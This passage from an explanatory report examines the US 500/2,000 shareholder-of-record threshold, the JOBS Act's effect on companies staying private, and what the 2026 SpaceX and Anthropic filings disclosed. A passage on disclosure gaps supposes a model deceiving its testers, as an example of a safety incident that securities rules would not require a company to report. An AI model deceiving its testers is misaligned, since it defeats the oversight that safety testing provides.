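| Must the company report? | Yes | No | Yes |

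The company has 5,400 real owners, but only 1,501 of them count under the current rule. Its 300 non-accredited holders are also below the separate limit of 500.

Neither of the main changes in 2012 alone would have freed this company from reporting. If Congress had raised the limit to 2,000 but still counted employees, the company would have had 4,501 shareholders. Excluding employees would have reduced the count to 1,501, which was still above the old limit of 500.

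The result could change if employees sold their shares. If 499 of them each sold some to a different accredited outsider, the count would reach 2,000 and the company would have to register. If the buyers were non-accredited, 200 such sales would be enough, because they would bring the count of non-accredited holders to 500. But if a second SPV bought the shares from all 499 employees, the total count would rise by only one, to 1,502, unless the SPV existed mainly to avoid the rule.

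If the company had already registered under the old limit, the new thresholds would not let it end its registration. It would need fewer than 300 holders to do so, and it would have 4,501 because employees are included in that count. One company could therefore have to report today while another with identical shareholders does not, because only the first reached the old limit before 2012.

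## Large private companies after 2012, and whether the law kept them private

Alon-Beck and Livingstone put the number of unicorns (private companies worth at least $1 billion) at around a dozen when the JOBS Act passed in 2012 and at nearly 1,000 worldwide ten years later, almost half of them American. Fortune's *Why companies like OpenAI and SpaceX are staying private longer* (2024) gives a later worldwide count of more than 1,400, together worth about $5 trillion. Bloomberg's *US IPO Rebound Does Little to Dent Private Markets’ Rapid Growth* (2025) counts nearly 800 in the United States alone, including three (SpaceX, Anthropic and OpenAI) worth over $100 billion each. These figures come from different data firms, and a billion dollars buys less than it did in 2012, but the increase is far too large for either fact to explain.

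Companies had begun to list later, and in smaller numbers, well before 2012, so the new shareholder limit may not have caused the boom in large private companies that closely followed it.

### When companies began to list later

The finance professor Jay Ritter is the usual source on American listings. His data leave out very small offerings and shell companies. The table uses his figures for technology companies, from *Initial Public Offerings* (Ritter, 2025).

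| Year | Technology listings | Median age at listing (years) | Median annual sales (2024 dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | 370 | 4 | $23 million |
| 2005 | 45 | 9 | $110 million |
| 2011 | 36 | 10 | $198 million |
| 2014 | 53 | 11 | $119 million |
| 2021 | 126 | 12 | $234 million |
| 2025 | 34 | 12 | $90 million |

Most of the rise in the median age of companies going public came before the JOBS Act. The median was 8 or 9 years for most of the 2000s and had reached 11 by 2009. In most years since 2013 it has been between 10 and 13. Comparisons that start in 1999 exaggerate the trend because the internet boom brought unusually young companies to market, whereas the median in the early 1990s was already 8 or 9 years.

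The number of IPOs fell long before the JOBS Act and recovered slightly after it. Ritter's data show an average of about 310 IPOs a year across all industries from 1980 to 2000, 99 a year from 2001 to 2011, and 126 a year from 2013 to 2025.

The total number of listed companies also fell early. Slides by de Fontenay (2023), a law professor at Duke, show 7,322 in 1996 and 3,671 in 2016. Bloomberg's figure for 2024 is around 4,000, so the total has held roughly steady since 2016. Measuring from the 1996 peak makes the decline look larger, since there were only 4,796 listed companies in 1976. Between 1996 and 2016, the average age of a listed company rose from 12 to 18 years, and its average market value quadrupled after inflation.

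### Theranos and Uber

Two scandals did much to turn legal scholars against unicorns. Theranos, founded in 2003, said it could run a wide range of blood tests on a few drops from a finger. It raised more than $700 million and reached a valuation of about $9 billion. In October 2015 the *Wall Street Journal*, relying partly on former employees, reported that Theranos did most of its tests on ordinary machines from other manufacturers. In 2018 the SEC accused the company and its founder, Elizabeth Holmes, of fraud. According to the SEC, Theranos had told investors to expect more than $100 million in revenue in 2014 but took in little more than $100,000. A jury convicted Holmes of defrauding investors in January 2022.

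Audited accounts would have exposed Theranos's revenue claim. A small reporting company would have had to file its 2014 annual report by the end of March 2015, more than six months before the newspaper story. The accounts would not have shown that the blood tests were unreliable, but a blood-testing company with almost no sales would have raised questions. The old shareholder limit might not have required Theranos to publish accounts, however, because much of its money came from a few wealthy families and funds, so it might have stayed under 500 holders.

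For years, outsiders knew the finances of Uber, a ride-hailing company founded in 2009, only from leaks and, from 2017, from figures it chose to give the press. Details of its conduct also became public in 2017. In February, a former engineer, Susan Fowler, published an account of sexual harassment at the company and of managers who ignored her complaints. In March, the *New York Times* revealed that Uber had used software to avoid officials trying to catch its drivers breaking local rules. In November, Uber admitted that hackers had taken data on 57 million riders and drivers a year earlier, and that it had paid them $100,000 to delete the data and keep quiet.

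Uber published its full accounts in April 2019, when it filed its S-1. They showed an operating loss of $3 billion in 2018 on revenue of $11.3 billion. Regular reports would have made Uber's finances public years earlier, but probably not the harassment complaints or the hacked data, because no SEC form then specifically required companies to disclose them. State laws did require both public and private companies to tell people about stolen data, and Uber had not complied.

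Alexander Platt, who wrote *Legal Guardrails for a Unicorn Crackdown*, thinks critics of large private companies have overreacted, and he defends these companies more fully in *Unicorniphobia*. The two scandals partly support him. Fraud law reached Theranos while it was private, and the energy company Enron filed SEC reports throughout its fraud. An accounting rule is also a poor way to find out how a company treats its staff or whether its product works. But this defence does not answer the narrower complaint that outsiders could not see what a company of Uber's size earned, owed or lost.

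### Shareholder counts at unicorn listings

Alon-Beck and Livingstone looked for the effect of the new limit in the filings of companies that went public between May 2011 and October 2021 at a value above $1 billion. For each company, they recorded the number of holders of record of the most widely held class of shares, using the version of the S-1 filed closest to the listing. They then fitted a straight line to the counts over time.

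Shareholder counts rose from 571 at LinkedIn and 1,070 at Facebook to 2,223 at Uber, 2,794 at Palantir and 3,702 at UiPath. Alon-Beck and Livingstone report that the average more than doubled after the JOBS Act, and they read this as a sign that companies let their counts grow once the law allowed it. They also say that a growing number of companies went public "in violation of" the new limit.

The second claim does not follow from the data, because the prospectus count includes employees who hold shares from compensation plans, whom the law mostly excludes from its own count, and because a company over the limit at its year-end still has 120 days to register. For each of the five companies in the study with more than 2,000 holders, the table shows how many holders would have to be excludable employees to bring the company below the limit, and when it would have had to register if it was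 over the limit at its last year-end.

| Company | Holders of record | Exclusions needed to fall below 2,000 | Listed | Registration due |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropbox | 2,658 | 659 | March 2018 | April 30, 2018 |
| Lyft | 2,301 | 302 | March 2019 | April 30, 2019 |
| Uber | 2,223 | 224 | May 2019 | April 30, 2019 |
| Palantir | 2,794 | 795 | September 2020 | April 29, 2020 |
| UiPath | 3,702 | 1,703 | April 2021 | May 31, 2021 |

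Dropbox, Lyft and UiPath listed before their deadlines, so they could have broken the rule only if they had exceeded the limit a full year earlier, not counting employees. The listing dates of Uber and Palantir are weaker evidence of compliance, but both companies could have been under the limit once employees were excluded. Uber would have needed only 224 current or former employees among its 2,223 holders, and it had more than 20,000 staff. Palantir, a data-analysis company founded in 2003, would have needed 795, which is plausible because it had been paying people in shares for so long. Either company could also have first exceeded the limit after its last year-end, in which case it would not yet have had to register.

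The prospectus may also overstate the relevant count because it covers the classes of shares that will exist after the listing, when preferred stock has usually converted into common stock. Before the listing, the two classes counted separately. A total above 2,000 is therefore weak evidence of a violation. This does not prove that all five companies complied, since the filings do not show how many holders were employees or how many of the others were accredited.

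The figures for the old limit have similar problems. LinkedIn's count of 571 holders dates from September 2011, four months after it listed and became a reporting company. Facebook's deadline had not arrived when Congress raised the limit.

The doubling is fragile because the earlier group is so small. The study's table has four listings before Facebook's, with an average of 367 holders, and 54 after it, with an average of 724. Facebook listed six weeks after the JOBS Act but had acquired its shareholders under the old limit, so it arguably belongs with the earlier companies. The software company Okta is wrongly among the first four, because the table dates its 2017 listing to April 2012. With both corrections, the average rises by about a third, from 546 to 717. A few very large counts also pull up the later average, and the median company in that group had only 471 holders.

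Some prospectuses state that the company has more owners than its register shows, because brokers hold shares for customers. Alon-Beck and Livingstone found this statement in the filings of 11 companies in the twelve years before the JOBS Act and of about 49 companies a year afterwards. They take it as proof that companies know who their real owners are, but the statement could equally be standard language that lawyers copied between prospectuses.

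The study is more useful for estimating how many unicorns the old rule could have reached, which is not quite the question it addresses. The old rule counted employees who owned shares, so the total number of holders in a company's prospectus is a reasonable measure for it. Of the 55 companies in the corrected later group, 25 had at least 500 holders when they listed and 30 had fewer. Snap, the owner of Snapchat, had 305 holders when it listed in 2017 at a value of more than $20 billion. Some of the 30 may have limited their number of holders for other reasons, but the old threshold would not have made them publish their accounts.

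### Why companies stay private

Several legal scholars blame the law for keeping large companies private. Jones (2019), a law professor who later ran the SEC division that oversees company reports, told Congress that the 500-holder limit had "prodded" growing companies to prepare for an IPO. She argued that once companies expected to become public, they began preparing for public scrutiny. This is a sensible account of what happened at Google, but it is harder to apply to the many companies that never came near 500 holders.

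De Fontenay (2017) makes the broadest version of the argument in *The Deregulation of Private Capital and the Decline of the Public Company*. She argues that public companies may have declined because the benefits of being public fell. Most observers had instead blamed the rising cost of being public, especially after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, but she says the decline began well before then. A company used to need the stock market to raise large sums and to let its investors sell their shares. Congress and the SEC gradually made both possible for private companies. She adds that private companies benefit from information that public companies pay to produce, because investors can use public share prices and reports to judge what a private competitor is worth. If she is right, the law helped keep companies private, but the shareholder limit was a late and fairly small part of it. George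 Georgiev, writing on the CLS Blue Sky Blog (2022), likewise blames the combined effect of a series of reforms.

Before the National Securities Markets Improvement Act of 1996, one of the earlier reforms, a start-up that sold shares privately to investors in several states had to follow each state's securities law. A venture capital fund with more than 100 investors had to register and accept rules like those for mutual funds. The act freed most private sales from the state rules and let a fund take any number of investors if all of them were wealthy enough. The threshold was $5 million of investments for a person and $25 million for an institution, according to NBER's *Regulatory Changes, Private Equity Markets, and the Decline of IPOs* (2020).

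In *The Deregulation of the Private Equity Markets and the Decline in IPOs*, Ewens and Farre-Mensa (2019) tested whether this mattered. They reasoned that older start-ups needed more money than young ones and so should gain more from the act. After 1996, older start-ups became more likely than young ones to raise money from other states and to raise very large sums. The gap grew most in states whose rules had differed most from those of other states, which is hard to attribute to the internet boom. As a check, Ewens and Farre-Mensa repeated the tests as if the law had changed in other years and found no significant effect, with one exception.

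The money available to older private start-ups then grew from $1.3 billion in 1995 to $14.1 billion in 2010 and $33 billion in 2015. By 2015, more than three-quarters of it came from investors that had not traditionally backed start-ups, such as private equity funds, hedge funds and mutual funds. Companies raised this money instead of going to the stock market. In an earlier version of the paper, Ewens and Farre-Mensa (2018) looked at start-ups that raised more than $150 million within seven years of their first venture funding. Of those that began before 1997, 83 percent had gone public in that time, compared with 42 percent of those that began later.

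The share of venture-backed start-ups that go public fell before the JOBS Act passed in 2012, which makes it hard to blame the act for the decline. Of the start-ups that first raised venture capital in 1994, 26 percent eventually went public, compared with 2 to 3 percent of those first funded in 2000 or later. A company funded in 2000 would normally have listed, sold itself or failed before 2012. The collapse of internet shares explains part of the drop. In the 2018 version of their paper, Ewens and Farre-Mensa called the deregulation of the 1990s a key driver of the decline in IPOs, but in the 2019 version they say only that the 1996 act may have contributed.

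They also found that founders who keep a larger stake are less likely to take their company public or sell it. To separate the effect of control from that of the company's quality, they used differences in how much money state pension funds had to invest locally, since founders who raise money when it is plentiful can keep more of their shares. This suggests that many companies stay private because their founders prefer it and are now able to keep them private. Under the old limit, such a founder might still have had to publish accounts, but would have kept control and would not have had to list the company.

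### Companies that stay just below a threshold

If the cost of regulation keeps companies off the stock market, listed companies should also try to stay below the sizes at which the rules become stricter. In *Regulatory Costs of Being Public*, Ewens, Xiao and Xu (2022) looked for this behavior among listed companies. Several SEC rules depend on a company's public float, the market value of the shares that outsiders hold. From 1992, companies with a float below $25 million could disclose less, and those below $75 million were exempt from the outside audit of internal controls under Sarbanes-Oxley. The JOBS Act added a $700 million threshold for newly listed companies.

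More companies than expected were just below each threshold, and fewer were just above it. This clustering appeared only in years when the rule applied. Companies got below the threshold mainly by financing themselves with debt instead of shares, without changing what the business did.

Ewens and colleagues used these clusters to estimate what the rules cost companies. A company slightly above a threshold will borrow to get under it, while one far above will accept the rules because the extra debt would cost more. For a company somewhere in between, the two costs are equal, so an estimate of what the extra debt costs it is also an estimate of what the rules cost it. For the median public company, they estimate a total cost of 4.1 percent of market value.

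That sum is substantial, but it explains little of the decline in listings. After 2000, a venture-backed company had an average 0.95 percent chance of going public in a given year. Removing all the estimated regulatory costs would raise that chance to 1.4 percent, which accounts for only 7.4 percent of the fall since the 1990s. Removing Sarbanes-Oxley alone would raise it to 0.96 percent.

The estimate omits the burden of starting to report, which matters for Section 12(g). Every company in the sample already published its accounts, so the clusters reflect only the burden of disclosing more. A private company that starts reporting also loses its secrecy, the consequence that worried Google most. The true share could therefore be higher than 7.4 percent, though it would have to be several times higher to be the main explanation.

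The exercise is hard to repeat with shareholder counts, because a private company's count usually becomes public only if the company lists. In the unicorn data, companies do not cluster just below 2,000 holders. Robinhood had 1,650, and the next company up, Uber, had 2,223. But those totals include employees, whom the limit mostly excludes, so a company could have managed its legal count closely without this being visible in the data.

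### How much the 2012 change explains

The 2012 JOBS Act cannot have caused the fall in listings after 2000, and it probably did little to raise the age at which the typical company lists. Other parts of the act made listing easier, and Ewens and colleagues cite research finding that IPOs partly recovered as a result. The higher shareholder limit may have indirectly helped companies stay private, because investment funds had also been subject to the old 500-holder limit and could now take more investors.

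Most start-ups can stay private only as long as they can raise enough money without listing. *Legal Guardrails for a Unicorn Crackdown* notes that in 2022 the SEC thought few companies would avoid the public markets to escape new disclosure rules, since private companies pay more for capital and have less access to it. This reasoning probably holds for ordinary companies but plainly not for the most sought-after ones. An analyst at the data firm PitchBook told Fortune that companies such as the payments firm Stripe can keep raising money to relieve the pressure to list, but that "most companies can't pull that lever."

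The change matters most for companies that had both plenty of private money and many shareholders, because the old rule would have set a deadline for publishing their accounts. Facebook expected to pass 500 holders in its seventh year. If Uber had done so at the same age, its accounts would have been due by the end of April 2017, two years before they appeared. Two years is something of an upper estimate, because the SEC's relief for options and restricted stock units would still have applied, and Uber could have delayed the deadline by rationing its shares or putting more investors into SPVs.

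The 2012 change therefore probably delayed the public accounts of dozens of companies by a few years, but it probably explains very little of the wider move away from the stock market. The dozens affected include some of the largest private companies of the period, so the public lost more information than their number suggests. The count of 25 listed unicorns with 500 or more holders also leaves out every company that had not listed by October 2021, and the higher limit could have affected those companies for the longest.

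## OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI as private companies, and the stock market filings of 2026

SpaceX, the rocket and satellite company Elon Musk founded in 2002, is among the companies the JOBS Act's higher shareholder limit could have affected for longest. When it first published its accounts, in May 2026, it owned xAI, a frontier AI developer Musk had started in 2023. Anthropic published its accounts that October, and OpenAI has yet to publish any. All three AI developers raised far more money privately than Google or Facebook did, and from few registered holders.

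### How the three companies raised money

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit funded by donations. In 2019 it set up a profit-making arm to take money from investors. Microsoft put in $1 billion that year and later raised its commitment to about $13 billion. The sums grew quickly after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. OpenAI raised $6.6 billion in October 2024 at a valuation of $157 billion, and in March 2025 it announced a round of up to $40 billion at $300 billion, with the Japanese group SoftBank as the main investor. By September 2026 it was seeking another $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026).

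Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and five others founded Anthropic in 2021. Augment, which holds a position in Anthropic, lists the later funding rounds in *Anthropic's S-1*. One round valued the company at $183 billion. Anthropic raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion in February 2026, and $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion in May. Large cloud companies provided $15 billion of the May money, which they had promised earlier. The memory-chip makers Micron, Samsung and SK hynix also took part, so some of Anthropic's new shareholders made parts its computing depends on.

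xAI raised $6 billion in December 2024. A company that sells shares privately usually sends the SEC a short notice, Form D, which gives the amount raised and the number of investors but no accounts. xAI's notice listed 97 investors. Even if each of them became a separate holder of record, the whole round used up less than 5 percent of the 2,000 that the law allows. Google and Facebook had approached the old limit mainly through their staff, whom the law now mostly ignores, and a few dozen large funds can supply billions of dollars without bringing a company anywhere near the new one.

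In March 2025 xAI bought X, the social network formerly called Twitter. SpaceX bought xAI on February 2, 2026, and paid partly with about 2.2 billion of its own shares.

### What outsiders could learn before the filings

Most of what the public knew about the three companies' finances came from the companies themselves, which chose what to announce and when. Anthropic often reported its "run-rate" revenue, which is revenue from a recent short period scaled up to a year. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* traces this figure from about $1 billion at the start of 2025 to $47 billion in May 2026. Anthropic's news page gave no newer figure after that. Run-rate revenue does not account for costs, and no outsider could check the figure.

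Investors' reports supplied some of the missing information. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* counted 999 SEC filings that mentioned Anthropic between January and July 17, 2026, none of them made by Anthropic itself. Amazon reported that it had lent Anthropic $8 billion between 2023 and 2025 through convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into shares, and that it had an option to invest up to $5 billion more. AllMind notes that Amazon also raised the value of its Anthropic stock by about $50.5 billion in the second quarter of 2026 because new investors had paid a higher price.

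Outsiders could sometimes estimate a private developer's losses from the accounts of a listed shareholder. Microsoft's report for July to September 2025 showed that its share of OpenAI's losses had reduced its own profit by $3.1 billion. Microsoft owned roughly 30 percent of OpenAI at the time, so OpenAI had probably lost around $10 billion in three months. This estimate was useful, but it was possible only because a listed company owned a large enough stake to have to report its share of the losses. It also did not show what OpenAI had spent the money on.

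Other sources were less reliable. IPO Monitor's *Anthropic, PBC* (2026), an automated tracker, still listed the company's valuation as $250 billion in late May, three months after investors had agreed on $380 billion.

### The notices against unauthorised share sales

People who could not invest directly looked for indirect ways to do so. In August 2025 OpenAI warned that its shares carried transfer restrictions and that a sale made without its consent might leave the buyer with nothing of value, and it specifically told investors to be careful of SPVs. Anthropic (2026) went further in *Unauthorized Anthropic stock sales and investment scams*, a notice first published on February 11. It said that it does not permit SPVs to acquire its stock and that any transfer its board has not approved is void, so the buyer would not appear on the company's books and would have no shareholder rights. Anthropic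 also warned against forward contracts (promises to hand over shares later) and digital tokens tied to its shares.

A reader commenting on the finance newsletter OnlyCFO suggested that the 2,000-holder limit was a main reason for both notices. The commenter argued that the people behind an SPV generally count as separate holders, so a company could not know how many holders it has. Banning SPVs, in the commenter's view, would give the two companies a defense if the SEC ever asked.

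An SPV normally counts as one holder unless the company has reason to know that it exists mainly to avoid reporting, so the legal premise is mostly wrong. A company concerned only about the shareholder limit would usually prefer one SPV with 300 investors to 300 direct investors.

A better version of the argument is that a company that refuses to deal with SPVs can more easily deny having arranged one to avoid reporting, because the exception depends on what the company knows. Requiring board approval for every transfer also helps limit the ordinary count of holders, since a company with thousands of employees could gain outside holders quickly if it let employees sell their shares to anyone. The limit is therefore a good reason to control transfers in general, though not to single out SPVs.

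Anthropic said it issued the notice because of invalid transfers and fraud, and did not mention the shareholder limit. Those reasons are believable. Fortune's (2026) report on Anthropic's confidential filing described demand for the May round as so intense that it raised concerns about "financial shenanigans". Transfer restrictions also help a private company protect its exemption from registering share sales, which it can lose if the first buyers quickly resell to the public. The limit may have been one of several considerations, but nothing in the notice shows that it was the main one.

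Despite the ban, IPO Monitor had linked 16 SPVs to Anthropic through their Form D notices by May 2026, though automated searches like this can make mistakes. Cape Fear Advisors found a fund that held its Anthropic exposure through an SPV and valued it at $134 million, about 18 percent of the fund's assets. Some of these SPVs may have bought shares with permission or before the ban, while others may have bought claims that Anthropic would refuse to recognise.

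### What SpaceX's filing made public

SpaceX published its S-1 on May 20, 2026, and listed in June. It had revenue of $18.7 billion and an operating loss of $2.6 billion in 2025, according to Fortune (2026). Because Musk controlled both SpaceX and xAI before the merger, accounting rules required SpaceX to present its earlier accounts as if the two companies had already been combined. The public therefore received figures for xAI from before SpaceX bought it. The table shows the results of the AI segment, which includes X, from SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

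| AI segment | January to March 2025 | January to March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $727 million | $818 million |
| Research and development | $908 million | $2,379 million |
| Operating loss | $936 million | $2,469 million |
| Capital expenditure | $2,567 million | $7,723 million |

Research spending more than doubled in a year while revenue grew by about an eighth. SpaceX's satellite internet business made an operating profit of $1,188 million in the first quarter of 2026, less than half the size of the AI segment's loss. The AI segment also accounted for three-quarters of SpaceX's capital expenditure. Without the filing, an outsider could have guessed that most of this spending went to AI but could not have shown it.

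The filing also covers dealings with insiders. xAI subsidiaries had agreed to lease computing equipment, for a total of about $20.2 billion, from Valor Equity Partners, an investment firm run by SpaceX director Antonio Gracias. A private company can make such a deal without telling the public.

One of the most useful disclosures concerned a competitor, Anthropic. On May 3 SpaceX agreed to supply it with computing power until May 2029. Augment reports a fee of $1.25 billion a month, which would come to about $45 billion over three years, but either side can cancel on 90 days' notice, so the firm commitment at any time is less than $4 billion. The public learned of these terms five months before Anthropic published its own S-1.

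According to *SpaceX Files Its S-1* (2026), a commentary on the filing, about 550 million people used the AI segment's services each month, and about 117 million used the AI features of Grok, xAI's chatbot. The first number mostly reflects the reach of the social network, so treating it as the number of AI users would overstate AI use several times over.

The amendment lists Musk's voting power after the offering as both 82.4 percent and 84.4 percent. The higher figure includes 350 million shares he could obtain by exercising options, and the two calculations also use share counts from different dates. Roughly a fifth of all votes come from 1.3 billion restricted shares that Musk can already vote but has not yet earned. He will earn most of them only if SpaceX reaches a series of market values and establishes a colony of a million people on Mars.

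Officials at large public pension funds had objected to SpaceX's voting structure before the filing, based on press reports. Two days after the S-1 was released, Fortune (2026) reported that it contained every provision they had criticised. The Council of Institutional Investors, which represents large shareholders, pointed out in a letter that June that the insiders' class of stock, which has ten votes per share, also elects 51 percent of the directors by itself (CII, 2026).

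SpaceX's bylaws also weaken the usual remedy for a false filing. Shareholders must bring their claims, including those under federal securities law, in a Texas business court or, if that court declines the case, in arbitration. They also can't bring class actions, in which many shareholders sue together. SpaceX concedes in the filing that for a small claim the cost of suing could exceed any recovery, and that a court might refuse to enforce some of these rules. If courts do enforce them, public filings will do less to keep SpaceX honest than they did for earlier reporting companies.

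### What Anthropic's filing made public

Anthropic confidentially sent the SEC a draft S-1 on June 1, 2026, and announced it the same day (Anthropic (2026), *Anthropic confidentially submits draft S-1 to the SEC*). The JOBS Act had created this confidential route for smaller companies in 2012, and the SEC opened it to companies of any size in 2017. SEC staff could therefore review Anthropic's accounts for almost five months before the public could see them. Anthropic (2026) announced the public filing on October 26. Anthropic went public on November 19 at $83 a share, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026).

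Anthropic's revenue for the first half of 2026 was $16.286 billion, according to the S-1 figures reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Flags Potential AI Harms and Business Costs* (2026). An updated filing on November 2 gave third-quarter revenue of about $17 billion, 47 percent more than in the second quarter, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). Second-quarter revenue was therefore about $11.6 billion, or $46 billion at an annual rate. That is very close to the $47 billion run-rate Anthropic announced in May, so the company's revenue announcements had been sound.

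The losses were new to the public and are easy to misread. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, estimates in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that Anthropic took in $3.9 billion more cash than it spent in the first half of the year. Yet its accounts show a loss of about $80 billion, most of it from convertible notes. As Anthropic's share price rose, the shares it owed the noteholders became more valuable, and accounting rules treat that increase as a loss even though no cash leaves the company. Amazon's $50.5 billion gain came from the same rise in Anthropic's share price. The third-quarter operating loss of $567 million is a better measure of the business than either headline number.

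Anthropic's future obligations were probably the most important disclosure. Hoffman, Gold and Goswami (2026), in *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses*, found $417 billion in future computing and infrastructure leases alone in the October filing. Mowshowitz put Anthropic's computing commitments at roughly $800 billion, and Fortune gave a total of about $895 billion from the November update, mostly for computing and infrastructure. That total is about 27 times Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026, although the payments will fall due over many years. If Anthropic could not pay, its suppliers and their lenders would suffer too, so even people who would never buy its shares had reason to want this figure earlier.

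Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) also set out who would control the company after the listing. A company owned by the seven founders would hold a single special share with 50.1 percent of the votes on general shareholder matters but no right to profits. A separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, elects a majority of the directors. Its trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and are meant to help balance profit against the company's stated public purpose. Mowshowitz concludes from the details that the founders and employees can together overrule the Trust. Investors had known about the Trust for years, but they could not judge how much power it had until they could read the rules governing it.

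### What the filings leave out

Parekh (2026), in *AI*, counted 94 pages of risks in Anthropic's S-1. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reported that they include a warning that the company's technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Few companies have told prospective shareholders anything comparable. But companies write risk factors partly to protect themselves from later lawsuits, and these warnings about what might go wrong do not have to include test results or a history of what has already gone wrong.

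Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic played down the danger. He says the filing mentions existential risk only briefly and mostly treats alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend, as an ordinary engineering matter. He also reports that Anthropic's central business plan is to have AI do the work of improving AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if this plan fails. The public learned this significant safety information because it was also significant to investors. Mowshowitz is a committed critic of AI development on safety grounds, so other readers may find the filing's tone less evasive than he does.

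The SEC's forms explain much of the gap. They ask about a company's business, money, managers and risks, and contain no specific question on:

- the training compute behind each model
- models that the company is training or has not released
- which safety tests it ran, and the results
- incidents in which a model behaved dangerously

A company must disclose such a fact only if omitting it would mislead investors or if it fits one of the general headings. The closest specific duty, in force since late 2023, requires a reporting company to file a Form 8-K within four business days of deciding that a cybersecurity incident is material, meaning important to a reasonable investor. A model deceiving its testers, without any breach or financial damage, would probably not qualify.

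Even the detailed financial tables give little information about AI models. SpaceX reports research and development for its AI segment as a single sum, so a reader cannot tell how much of the $2.4 billion went on training a new version of Grok. The note in its accounts about the Anthropic contract gives the contract's length and how it can be ended, but not the amount of computing involved. An official could not tell from these figures whether a particular training run had passed 10^26 operations.

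### OpenAI's postponed listing

OpenAI had also sent the SEC a confidential draft by June 2026. At the end of that month, *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn* (Dina, 2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was holding out for a $1 trillion valuation. In September, Altman told Fortune that the company would not rush (Estrada, 2026, *OpenAI’s IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount*).

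As of December 1, OpenAI expected to list in the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes. It had lowered its private fundraising target to at most $20 billion, at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, because investors had shown less interest than it hoped. Radar Digital's *OpenAI struggles to raise US$ 20 billion and postpones IPO* (2026) reported that OpenAI had raised about $11 billion so far and that its operating losses were nearly 24 times Anthropic's. Anyone can now check Anthropic's figure in an SEC filing, but the public will have to rely on press reports and inference for OpenAI's until its S-1 becomes public.

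### Whether the shareholder limit or money brought them in

Google filed on the last day that Section 12(g) allowed, and its founders wrote that the deadline had hurried them. There is no comparable evidence for SpaceX or Anthropic. If SpaceX had exceeded the limit when its fiscal year ended on December 31, 2025, its registration would have been due by April 30, 2026, three weeks before it published its S-1. Anthropic, which did not file publicly until October, would have faced the same deadline if its fiscal year also follows the calendar year. A company that passed the limit during 2026 would have until the end of April 2027. Either company could have anticipated that deadline, as Facebook did, but it did not require either of them to list in 2026.

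SpaceX's amendment does not give the number of holders of record in its description of capital stock or its discussion of dividends, where companies often put it. But the amendment shows that this number would reveal little. Gracias's firm holds about 503 million SpaceX shares through 30 funds and companies, which count as 30 holders of record however many people have money in them. SpaceX also had several classes of stock before it listed, and the law generally counts the holders of each class separately. Its employee plans used their own non-voting class, and most of the employees holding it would not have counted toward the threshold anyway.

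The evidence that SpaceX needed money is much stronger. At the end of March it had $15.9 billion in cash, after spending $10.1 billion on capital projects in three months, and it owed $20 billion on a short-term loan due in September 2027. It expected to receive about $74.4 billion from the offering, and the first use it named was AI computing infrastructure. Listed shares would also help it pay for acquisitions. In April it had obtained an option to buy the coding company Cursor for $60 billion in stock.

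Anthropic is a less obvious case, because it was not short of cash. Mowshowitz calculates that it had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion of it. But that would cover only about 15 percent of its $895 billion in commitments. In the November amendment, Anthropic was selling 97 percent of the shares on offer, so the listing was mainly a way to raise money for the company, not for existing shareholders to cash out. Competition may also have affected the timing. Fortune mentioned speculation in June that if Anthropic listed first, it could reduce demand for OpenAI's shares.

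The need for capital therefore explains both listings better than Section 12(g) does. But it is an unreliable substitute for a legal duty, because the company and its investors decide when to publish. OpenAI has been able to delay its listing for months while it looks for more private money.

The old rule might have made SpaceX publish its accounts much sooner. Its filing describes a 2017 plan that lets all its US employees buy shares at a discount. Before the JOBS Act, those employees would have counted toward the threshold once they held shares in their own names. If 500 of them had done so by the end of 2017, SpaceX would have had to register by April 30, 2018, eight years before it published its accounts. It might have designed the plan differently to avoid this, as Facebook did with its restricted stock units. Anthropic and OpenAI grew later, so the old rule would have made their accounts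 public perhaps only a year or two sooner, but in those years they became some of the most valuable companies in the world.

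## Proposals to count real owners or company size instead of registered shareholders

Antonio Gracias's firm held SpaceX stock through funds, each of which counted as a single holder. In October 2021 Allison Herren Lee, then a Democratic SEC commissioner, proposed counting the people behind such vehicles, an approach called a look-through. Other proposals would require a company to report once it reaches a certain value or revenue, regardless of who holds its shares. Neither idea has become law, and since 2025 the SEC has been working to reduce reporting duties.

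### Lee's plan for a look-through

Lee set out her plan in a speech on October 12, 2021. According to Cooley PubCo's *SEC commissioners speak* (2021), she blamed the "explosive growth" of private markets partly on Congress and the SEC, which had relaxed the rules over several decades. She compared the situation to the early 1930s and early 1960s, when Congress had extended reporting to parts of the market that investors could not see into. She said that share registers no longer had any meaningful relationship to the number of actual investors in most companies, and that even some of the largest and most widely traded companies had too few holders of record to fall under Section 12(g).

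Brokers hold most listed shares in street name, but Lee acknowledged some evidence that the practice is less common in private markets, and she wanted the SEC to study it. In a large start-up, owners missing from the shareholder register are more likely to have invested through funds and SPVs. Lee suggested counting the investors in those too, though more tentatively than for brokers' accounts.

The plan soon appeared on the SEC's twice-yearly agenda of possible rules. In a one-sentence entry, quoted in Crowdfund Insider's *12(g) Rule is on the SEC's Agenda for a Change*, the SEC said its staff were considering changes to the definition of "held of record". Two Republican commissioners, Hester Peirce and Elad Roisman, objected in December 2021, pointing out that the JOBS Act had raised the thresholds to help start-ups, according to National Law Review's *SEC Commissioners Peirce and Roisman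 Criticize Chair Gensler's Regulatory Agenda* (2021).

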